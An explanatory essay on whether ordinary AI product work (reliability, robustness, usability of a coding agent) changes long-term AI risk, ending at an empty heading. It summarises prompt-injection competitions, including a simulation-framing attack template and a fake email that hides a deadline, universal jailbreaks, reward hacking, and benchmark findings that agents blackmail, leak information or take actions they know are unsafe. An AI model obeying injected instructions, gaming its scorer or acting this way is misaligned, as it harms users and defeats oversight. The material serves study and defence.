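# Whether Ordinary AI Product Engineering Reduces or Increases Long-Term Risk

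## Product engineering and long-term AI risk

Product engineering at an artificial intelligence (AI) company is the work of making a system useful to its current users, such as fixing errors, improving uptime, securing the tools the system can call, and designing the interface. Long-term risk is the chance that later, much more capable AI causes an irreversible catastrophe because people lose control of it, somebody misuses it, or it concentrates power in very few hands. People who take that risk seriously disagree about how everyday product work affects it. Some think a company that learns to build dependable products also learns something about building safe ones. Others reply that the work leaves the risk unchanged, either because customers would pay for dependable products anyway or because the work fixes the wrong failures. Still others think better products bring in money and users,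 which makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

### A team and its coding agent

Suppose a team maintains a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and looks things up on the web, while a person assigns the task and checks the result. Over one quarter, the team does three things. It finds out why some runs stop halfway or end in broken code, and reduces the number of failed runs. It hardens the agent against malicious instructions in web pages, a kind of attack called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this attack as placing instructions in outside content to make the model do something its user did not ask for. The team also simplifies the interface, so that users get fewer permission requests and can see more easily what the agent has done.

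The team is invented, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on a similar real change. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that used to ask users to approve individual actions, which they did 97% of the time. In auto mode, a classifier instead reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, while separate probes scan incoming material such as web pages for attempts to hijack the agent. Among sessions flagged by the company's safety pipeline, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode ones. Business customers who used auto mode also shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes submitted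 for review.

These numbers come from the company that makes the product. They also compare users who had chosen different settings, so part of each gap may come from differences between those users. Still, one change to the product was associated with fewer interruptions, fewer accidents and more output, which shows how hard it is to separate these effects.

### Where product work begins and ends

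The same companies also do two other kinds of work. Research on new models aims to improve general capabilities, meaning a system's ability across typical tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives as examples accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and sequential decision-making in typical environments. Dedicated safety work aims directly at preventing catastrophe. It includes alignment research (getting a system to pursue what people intend), securing model weights against theft, and writing the rules a company uses to decide whether a system is safe to release.

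Product engineers mostly build on models that other people have trained. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is a guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It argues that training larger models on more data probably does the most to hasten very powerful AI, while fine-tuning and building applications contribute less directly. However, it adds that good products attract investment, which pays for the next model.

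The boundary between product engineering and work that raises capability is blurry in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a run of complaints to three changes in the product layer. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. A bug had kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. A new instruction to keep answers short had lowered the score on one coding evaluation by 3%. Users found the agent less intelligent, although the API, which outside developers use to call the company's models, had not changed. Fixing these problems was ordinary product engineering, and it made the agent more capable on typical tasks. Our imaginary team's work on failed runs could easily have the same effect.

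Security work can include model training. When OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser to resist a new class of prompt injections, it shipped stronger safeguards around the model and a new model trained against attacks. Interface and infrastructure work can also overlap with safety research. *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022), by Ought, which was then building the app Elicit, describes a plan for a software layer that records every call to a language model. Any product team might want such a layer, but Ought also wanted to use the records as training examples for a proposed way of building safer AI, in which a model learns to reproduce the results of a slower process that people can inspect.

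Product engineering is defined by its purpose, so a security patch for paying customers counts even if it involves training a model. This classification does not determine how the patch affects long-term risk.

### Compared with what?

The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If an engineer on a team building an AI agent fixes a fault that a colleague would have fixed a week later, the fix may spare thousands of users a failed run, but the engineer's counterfactual effect is one week of better service. Without the whole team, the company might have hired another team, or its customers might have moved to a competitor with an equally good agent.

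In Anthropic's figures, a similar sort of safeguard made a large difference on one model and hardly any on others, at least against the set of attacks tested. The company commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 720 prompt-injection attempts against its latest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against the same models without those safeguards was only 0.09%, so there was almost nothing for them to stop. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

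An extra engineer at an AI company probably adds some work to the total, whether the effect is good or bad. 80,000 Hours considers it a weak argument that no individual's work matters because somebody else would have done it. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the runner-up, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent.

### Differential progress

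Much of the dispute depends on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) discussed threats that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible. Bans get broken, and with some technologies a single violation could be terminal. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, sensors and diagnostics before new biological weapons appear.

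The idea does not by itself imply slowing AI down. In the same paper, Bostrom called it desirable to get superintelligence *early*, arguing that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. *Existential Risks* therefore provides no simple way to judge a coding agent. *Differential technology development* (2022) later recast the proposal as a tool for governing innovation, which would likewise delay technologies that increase risk and prioritize defensive, safety or substitute technologies.

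Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom and bring the idea down to the scale of a single research project. More capable models often do better on safety measures without anyone trying, so an improvement in such a measure proves little. They ask that safety research improve safety more than it would have improved by default. This is the sense of differential progress that matters for product work:

differential gain = safety with the work − safety expected from general progress alone

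If an agent's resistance to some attack would have risen by 10 points over the year simply because the models got better, and the team's work takes the rise to 12, the differential gain is 2. (The numbers are made up. In real cases the hard part is estimating the 10.)

The team's three tasks get different results on this test. A stronger model would probably eliminate many of the failed runs within months, so most of the gain from reducing them now looks like default progress, and any increase in general capabilities as a side effect counts as a capabilities externality. Hardening the agent does better on the test because OpenAI regards prompt injection as a long-term security challenge, which suggests that it does not expect better models alone to solve it. The result for the interface depends on the details. A clear record of what the agent did helps a person supervise it, but merely removing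 the permission requests might not. Even a differential gain in the safety of today's product might not reduce long-term risk if none of it carries over to much more capable systems.

### Reduces, increases, or neither

Ought makes the most direct case that product engineering reduces long-term risk. It argues that researchers now have concrete ideas for safer AI, and that the work needed to turn them into working systems looks a lot like product development. It even calls interface design an alignment problem, since people can reason better about a system whose decision-making they can follow. But the argument is narrower than the post's title suggests. Ought was building a product around legible reasoning, and it warned that too many crowd-pleasing features would pull it away from that purpose. The coding-agent team could apply the argument to its record of the agent's actions, but less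 easily to uptime.

80,000 Hours makes a broad case that product engineering at frontier AI companies, those with the most capable models, increases risk. It argues that the vast majority of jobs there, including product and design roles, mainly boost the company and speed up progress towards transformative AI. It recommends avoiding these roles unless one has great trust in the company's leadership. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is harsher and calls assisting frontier research "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". That judgement assumes that no leading laboratory is on track to solve alignment. It also concerns research, so it applies to a product team only if product work supports the research, through revenue or in some other way. Where the team works therefore matters a great deal. As one alternative, 80,000 Hours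 recommends companies that build AI products without pushing the world towards transformative AI, where an engineer might do exactly the same daily work.

The remaining answer, "neutral", is ambiguous because people use it for three different claims. All three appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. The organisation asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI should take a role that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. The question was broader than product engineering, but the same reasoning applies.

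One claim is that a single engineer's effect is tiny. One expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds 1/6,000. Another thought that speeding up capabilities is bad, other things equal, but that one engineer's contribution is usually small enough for other benefits to outweigh the harm. The first expert expressly excluded significant laboratories and funders from this argument. Even for individuals, a small share of a very large harm can still be worth avoiding.

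A different claim is that sizeable effects cancel out. One respondent saw considerations "in both directions of comparable magnitudes", because faster progress leaves less time for work on alignment and governance but might also mean fewer developers in the race at the critical moment. Bostrom also uses "neutral" in this sense, for advances that help offence and defence equally. A team that believes this of its own work has good reason to do more of the part that lowers risk and less of the part that raises it.

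Another claim is that nobody knows whether product engineering raises or lowers long-term risk. The same respondent listed one effect of faster progress, less time for geopolitics to change, as unclear, and advised against confidence in any overall answer. An effect of unknown sign could still be very large. In arbitrary units, a tiny effect might lie between −0.01 and +0.01, a cancelling one might consist of −5 and +5, and one of unknown sign could lie anywhere from −5 to +5. Of these, only the tiny effect gives much reason to stop thinking about the question.

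### Agreeing on the facts

Suppose two members of the team, Marta and Joe, agree on all the facts. Both believe that their work cut serious accidents from 6.3% of flagged sessions to 2.4%. They also believe that it made the agent more popular, brought forward the company's next model by a few days, and thereby raised the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. They still disagree about whether the work did good, as Joe says, or harm, as Marta says.

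Joe is counting the harm avoided now, to customers whose data survived, while Marta is counting the change in long-term risk. In Bostrom's terms, a deleted database is an "endurable" loss, one people recover from, and his rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Taken strictly, that rule excludes the 39 sessions from the calculation. Marta might add that one in a billion, multiplied by the roughly eight billion people alive, is eight expected deaths, not counting future generations.

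Joe can accept her arithmetic and still answer that he owes something to his customers, or that remote chances should not weigh so heavily against harms he can see and prevent. Bostrom's position is partly compatible with this answer, because he calls his rule a rule of thumb at best and says that endurable risks can still be serious. Better measurements of the coding agent would not settle the disagreement, which is about how much each kind of harm should count. Both could be right on their own terms, since the quarter's work may have spared customers real losses and also made a later catastrophe very slightly more likely.

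## What reliability, robustness and usability do for safety

The coding-agent team's three tasks correspond to three properties, each of which prevents some failures but does little to prevent others. Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended in normal use, and the team improved it by reducing failed runs. Robustness is how well a system keeps working under unusual inputs or deliberate attack, such as malicious instructions in a web page. Usability is how easily people can get a system to do what they want and see what it has done.

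### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when nothing in a system fails, contrary to what engineers often assume. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings.

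Her software example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed during its descent. The landing legs generated spurious signals when they deployed, which was expected. The software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Neither the legs nor the software had failed. The designers had not accounted for how the two would interact, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

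The same distinction applies to agents. Suppose a criminal asks a coding agent for a program that locks a hospital's computers until somebody pays, and the agent produces working code every time. The agent is reliable but unsafe, and making it more reliable makes it more dangerous. Users can also cause harm by mistake. A tired engineer might tell the agent to empty a database table without realising that it still holds customer records, and a reliable agent would delete them.

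Suppose another agent stops and asks for help whenever its confidence is low. Its users would call it unreliable because it leaves many tasks unfinished, but it rarely destroys anything. Leveson calls a system designed to fail into a safe state "fail-safe". But stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Leveson describes a similar conflict with automated train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency.

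A good refusal and a breakdown look the same in a simple count of completed tasks. Leveson makes the same point about human operators, who have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that were wrong for the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators contributed to the accident by following their instructions.

Reliability still matters for safety, because safeguards also have to work. An agent that is supposed to stop before deleting customer data is not safe if it stops only nine times out of ten. Hendrycks wrote in comments for the Alignment Newsletter in 2021 that "it's hard to be safe without high reliability." He worried that a powerful system might work well in familiar conditions and then, in a novel or extreme situation, start vigorously pursuing the wrong thing. His view is compatible with Leveson's, since reliability helps when the requirement being met is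 itself safe.

### Counting nines

Engineers often measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log10(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine divides the number of failures by ten.

For most products, each additional nine of reliability is worth less than the one before. Over 1,000 tasks, going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 90 failures, and going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only nine more. At some point, the remaining failures do little enough harm to tolerate.

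Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this reasoning does not hold when a single failure is permanent. For simplicity, they assume that existential catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate. An extra nine of reliability then makes a catastrophe ten times less likely in any given period and makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. The expected wait is ten years if the risk is 10% a year, 100 years if it is 1%, and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% therefore adds 90 years, and cutting it again to 0.1% adds another 900.

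The argument concerns how reliably a system avoids catastrophe, though, while the coding-agent team measures how reliably its agent finishes tasks. The team could raise its success rate from 99% to 99.9% without affecting the risk of catastrophe, for instance if the remaining danger came from the agent fulfilling users' harmful requests. The argument therefore supports work on rare, severe failures much more than work on the average run.

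### Why long tasks need reliable steps

Agents work in many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If a task has n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error makes the task fail, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

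Each extra nine of per-step reliability lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and at 99.9%, a 693-step task. The agent has not learned any new skill, but it can now do jobs it would almost certainly have failed before. Reliability is therefore itself a capability for agents, and a team cannot count every gain in reliability as a pure gain in safety. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the "capability-reliability gap" a major barrier to building useful agents.

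The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. An average success rate of 99% per step is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99% on a 100-step task. The task success rate is 99% if one run in 100 goes wrong at every step and the others have no errors, and 0% if every run contains exactly one error.

Agents can also correct their own errors. Suppose a coding agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but finds and repairs 90% of those errors by running tests. Its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. But a mistaken assumption early in a task can make later errors more likely. The formula is useful for seeing how much small error rates can matter, but it is a poor way to predict how a particular agent will perform.

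### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Most tests of agents report accuracy, the share of tasks completed correctly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

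The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data format, made tools fail with 20% probability, and, after each agent finished, asked it how confident it was. From these runs they calculated twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. "Robustness" here covers only accidental changes, because they did not test deliberate attacks.

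One of the metrics, outcome consistency, shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 on this metric, and so does one that fails five times out of five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistent failure scores well because people can plan around it. If a team knows that its agent always fails at a certain kind of database change, it can give that job to a person.

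Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists agents with accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%. Their overall reliability varies much less, from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale that ends at 1. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on it, higher than an agent that solved about four times as many tasks. These figures replace lower ones in an early version of the group's paper, whose faulty formula scored any task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome.

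The researchers conclude that large gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But how small the gains look depends partly on the scale. From the bottom to the top of the tracker's ranking, the gap to perfect reliability shrinks by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Between the same two agents, the gap to perfect accuracy shrinks by 70%, from 83.3 to 25.4 percentage points. On this measure, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores.

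In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that reliability will keep rising in a straight line, which would make agents fully reliable in three years. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue.

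Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. A sufficiently capable model might not need the separate measurement, since an agent that is always right is also consistent, but they say current models are far from that point. Their results suggest that better models solve part of the problem. Recent models estimate their overall chance of success better and break fewer rules, but they have improved little in consistency, and larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones.

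The weakest results are in some ways the most worrying for safety, because an agent that stops whenever it is unsure is only safe if it tends to be unsure when it is about to make a mistake. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scored only 0.54 on a measure of whether its confidence separates successes from failures. Roughly speaking, given one task it had solved and one it had failed, it reported higher confidence on the solved one 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can have this problem. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and solves 80% of them, its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it failed.

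The researchers kept safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare but severe failures. In the tracker, the agent ranked second for reliability broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, compared with about 1% for the agent ranked third, which is a small example of Leveson's distinction. The researchers also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user intends.

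These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, and a language model judged whether agents broke rules. The researchers also discovered that agents could reach GAIA's answers, often by browsing to a public copy, and they blocked the routes they found before publishing the final version. Without that fix, an agent that consistently copied the answers would have looked both accurate and reliable.

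### Accidents and attackers

Unusual inputs can be accidental or designed to cause trouble. In the Princeton tests, most agents handled accidental faults such as broken tools and changed data formats well, but some had more trouble with reworded instructions. According to the tracker, when the researchers paraphrased the tasks, the most affected agent kept 76% of its original accuracy and the least affected kept 96%.

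Good average performance is weak evidence of security, because attackers search for inputs that make an agent fail. A sentence that confuses the agent might come up only once in a million ordinary conversations, if at all, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day.

Public competitions provide some of the best data on attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every behaviour tested.

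*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a later competition with a more specific goal. Attackers controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment, and had to use it to make the agent take a harmful action. They usually also had to keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

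About 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition, but this does not show that security did not change, because the tasks, models and criteria for success were different. The rates also do not apply directly to everyday use, because attackers in the later competition could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information. Even so, a success rate of 0.5% is not negligible for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 139 attempts. In practice, success depended heavily on the target, and nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

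*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which studied classification tasks, found that without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. When developers trained models on examples of attacks, larger models learned more from each example but needed more computing power for the same gain. Attackers had the advantage at every size tested, although the trends suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if they kept increasing both model size and this kind of training.

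The competition results are similar. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between models' scores on a difficult science test and the success rate of attacks on them, and with so few models it was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded at nearly twice the rate. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, at rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

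Newer models can also be more robust to attacks. When the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is biased in favour of Gemini 3 Pro, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but had had no chance to adapt any to Gemini 3 Pro.

A model's resistance to attack seems to depend more on how much effort the company puts into defence than on how capable the model is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) bases this conclusion on the institute's own tests and on competition data in which capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. For requests about biological misuse, they took 10 minutes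 to find one in one leading system and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They have still found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested.

Models also share weaknesses. In the 2026 competition, one attack template told the agent it was inside a simulation, and it worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A company that uses one model to check another may get less protection than it expects, because the same attack could work on both.

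Hendrycks gives a reason why this sort of robustness might matter for much more powerful systems. Developers often train a model using another model that scores its outputs. Training then favours whatever gets a high score, including outputs that exploit the scorer's mistakes. This is called reward hacking, and it puts the scorer in much the same position as a system under attack. In his comments for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks argued that such scorers need to withstand this pressure. The problem is related to teaching a coding agent to ignore malicious web pages, though doing that does not automatically make a scorer harder to fool.

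### Checking an agent's work

Usability affects safety because people can catch errors that the agent and its safeguards miss. Rabanser and colleagues describe human review as a backstop, and think it helps explain why AI coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability. A bad suggestion does little more than annoy a programmer who reads and rejects it, but review offers no protection if he approves the suggestion unread.

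Too many warnings can lead people to stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Permission requests in coding agents could also cause alarm fatigue, because a person who has approved the last hundred requests has little reason to expect trouble from the next one. The high approval rate that Anthropic reported does not prove that users had stopped reading the requests, since most may have been harmless.

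This can partly cancel the benefit of a more reliable agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its changes, and its users read every change and catch 80% of the mistakes. Mistakes then get through in 2% of changes. If the company reduces the mistake rate to 3%, and the users stop reading because they rarely find anything wrong, mistakes get through in 3% of changes, so the better agent produces worse results. This over-reliance is especially likely if the agent sounds equally confident about its good and bad work.

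An interface can make it easier or harder for users to check what an agent has done. Most users see only the agent's final response, which a concealed attack is designed to make look normal. A complete log of the agent's actions contains the evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues note that such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The coding-agent team could instead show a short list of the actions that matter most, such as deleted files, changed permissions and data sent to other computers. The list should come from the software that carried out the commands, because an attacker who controls the model can also influence how it describes its work. Users can also judge a permission request more easily if it describes the effect, such as deleting 4,200 customer records, than if it shows only a line of code.

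There is little direct evidence about which designs work best. Rabanser and colleagues call the question of how well agents collaborate with people "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". Older fields of engineering offer some guidance. Leveson argues that many accidents blamed on operators result from the design of the automation they use or the organisation they work in. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper on system safety, recommends removing hazards and opportunities for human error through design, and gives the example of connectors that make incorrect wiring harder.

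For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to withhold the password for the production database. The agent could not delete customer records there even if an attacker hijacked it and the user approved every request. It also could not help if the database failed at night, when some users would most want its help.

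## Telling a safety gain from a capability gain

Withholding the production password makes the coding agent safer without making it more capable. Most of the team's changes are harder to classify because they improve both safety and capability. If an agent reads code more accurately, it deletes the wrong file less often and finishes more work. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed measuring both effects to separate them.

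### Two measurements

Hendrycks and Mazeika start from the view that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety. A smarter model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage if someone directs it maliciously. Likewise, a person can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

They therefore ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both a safety metric and some correlate of general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising ordinary images. Researchers can then estimate how much of the safety improvement was default progress.

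Suppose that, across past models, each capability point has come with one safety point. An update to the coding agent adds 8 capability points and 10 safety points, so

differential gain = 10 − (1 × 8) = 2

The company could truthfully announce a 10-point safety improvement, but any equally large capability gain would have brought 8 of those points. Hendrycks and Mazeika also discuss improving the safety-capabilities ratio, which this update did by adding 1.25 safety points per capability point instead of the usual 1. A different update that added 2 safety points and no capability would have the same differential gain, and it would fit their more cautious advice better because it has no capabilities externality.

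The result depends heavily on the assumed exchange rate between capability and safety. If a capability point normally brings 1.3 safety points, the first update falls 0.4 points short of the default. If it normally brings 0.8, the update exceeds the default by 3.6 points.

Their example of a property that passes the test is anomaly detection, or noticing when an input is unlike those a system normally handles. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this. One method they plot improved detection only about as much as you would expect from its extra accuracy, so they do not count it as making the model safer than it would have been by default. But researchers can improve detection without adding much accuracy.

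Truthfulness is more complicated because it combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. For example, a coding agent becomes more accurate when it gets better at reading test results, but it can become more honest without getting better at programming if it starts admitting when it hasn't run the tests.

User preferences are the most awkward example for a product team. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs people rate highly, and researchers dispute how it affects the pace of AI progress. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their ratings of summaries or code can make a model more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling more lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of user preferences. A product team can hardly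 ignore whether customers like the product, but it shouldn't treat their approval as a measure of safety.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them.

### What *Safetywashing* measured

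Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger study of which measures of safety simply follow capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

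They collected each model's results on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, and used it as a single capability score. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. In the examples they list, it ranges from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

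Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety measure, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety measure at that level tracks capability about as closely as another capability test would. They called anything below 40% low.

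| Measure | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Accuracy of stated probabilities | 95.5%* |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
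| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Match between confidence and accuracy | 20.1%* |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
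| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

*Correlation with accuracy on one knowledge test, not with the combined score.

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed both capability and the amount of computing power used in training. TruthfulQA scores had an 83.1% correlation with training compute, so a company could expect a better score just from training a bigger model. The negative result for weapons knowledge is unsurprising, since models that know more biology also know more dangerous biology. More capable chat models were also more sycophantic, which is a more interesting result.

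The two calibration measures show how much the choice of metric matters. Suppose one model is 90% confident in each answer and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But part of the Brier score depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, and this is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score even though the two are equally well calibrated.

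Ren and colleagues say that developers can still use the Brier score to compare calibration methods on a single model, but they doubt that developers will keep to such limits once a measure becomes popular. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions as a check on ordinary question-answering, and scores on those questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind have still reported these scores as a safety result.

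### Newer models and agents

The *Safetywashing* figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, and mostly concern how models answer questions. Wang, Han and colleagues asked a related question about agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning.

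In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents have done and labels each one safe or unsafe. When the researchers gave both kinds of record equal weight, the scores had a correlation of +0.71 with general knowledge. When they used the same answers but scored only how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless, the correlation was +0.16. This second correlation had been +0.85 for the first nine models, so a team that stopped there would have reached the opposite conclusion.

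Another apparent finding disappeared in the same way. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A company that compares half a dozen of its own models could easily mistake a chance correlation for a real one.

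A program that labels every record unsafe gets a headline score of 0.690 on R-Judge. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Low capability can also look like safety. In AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models and one of the lowest science scores. The safety score does not separate refusing from failing, so an agent that tries to help a criminal and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Failure may explain part of Llama's result, and it would be a poor reason to trust a more capable version of the model.

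*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point with two OpenAI models. People might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. This doesn't mean GPT-5's developers were more careless.

Wang and colleagues also found that more knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks (+0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios (−0.44). These are rough estimates, based on about 20 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, likewise describes preliminary evidence that more capable agents are sometimes easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. In several of those benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. This fits the *Safetywashing* results,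 in which more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but did not behave better in text games.

### Testing the coding agent

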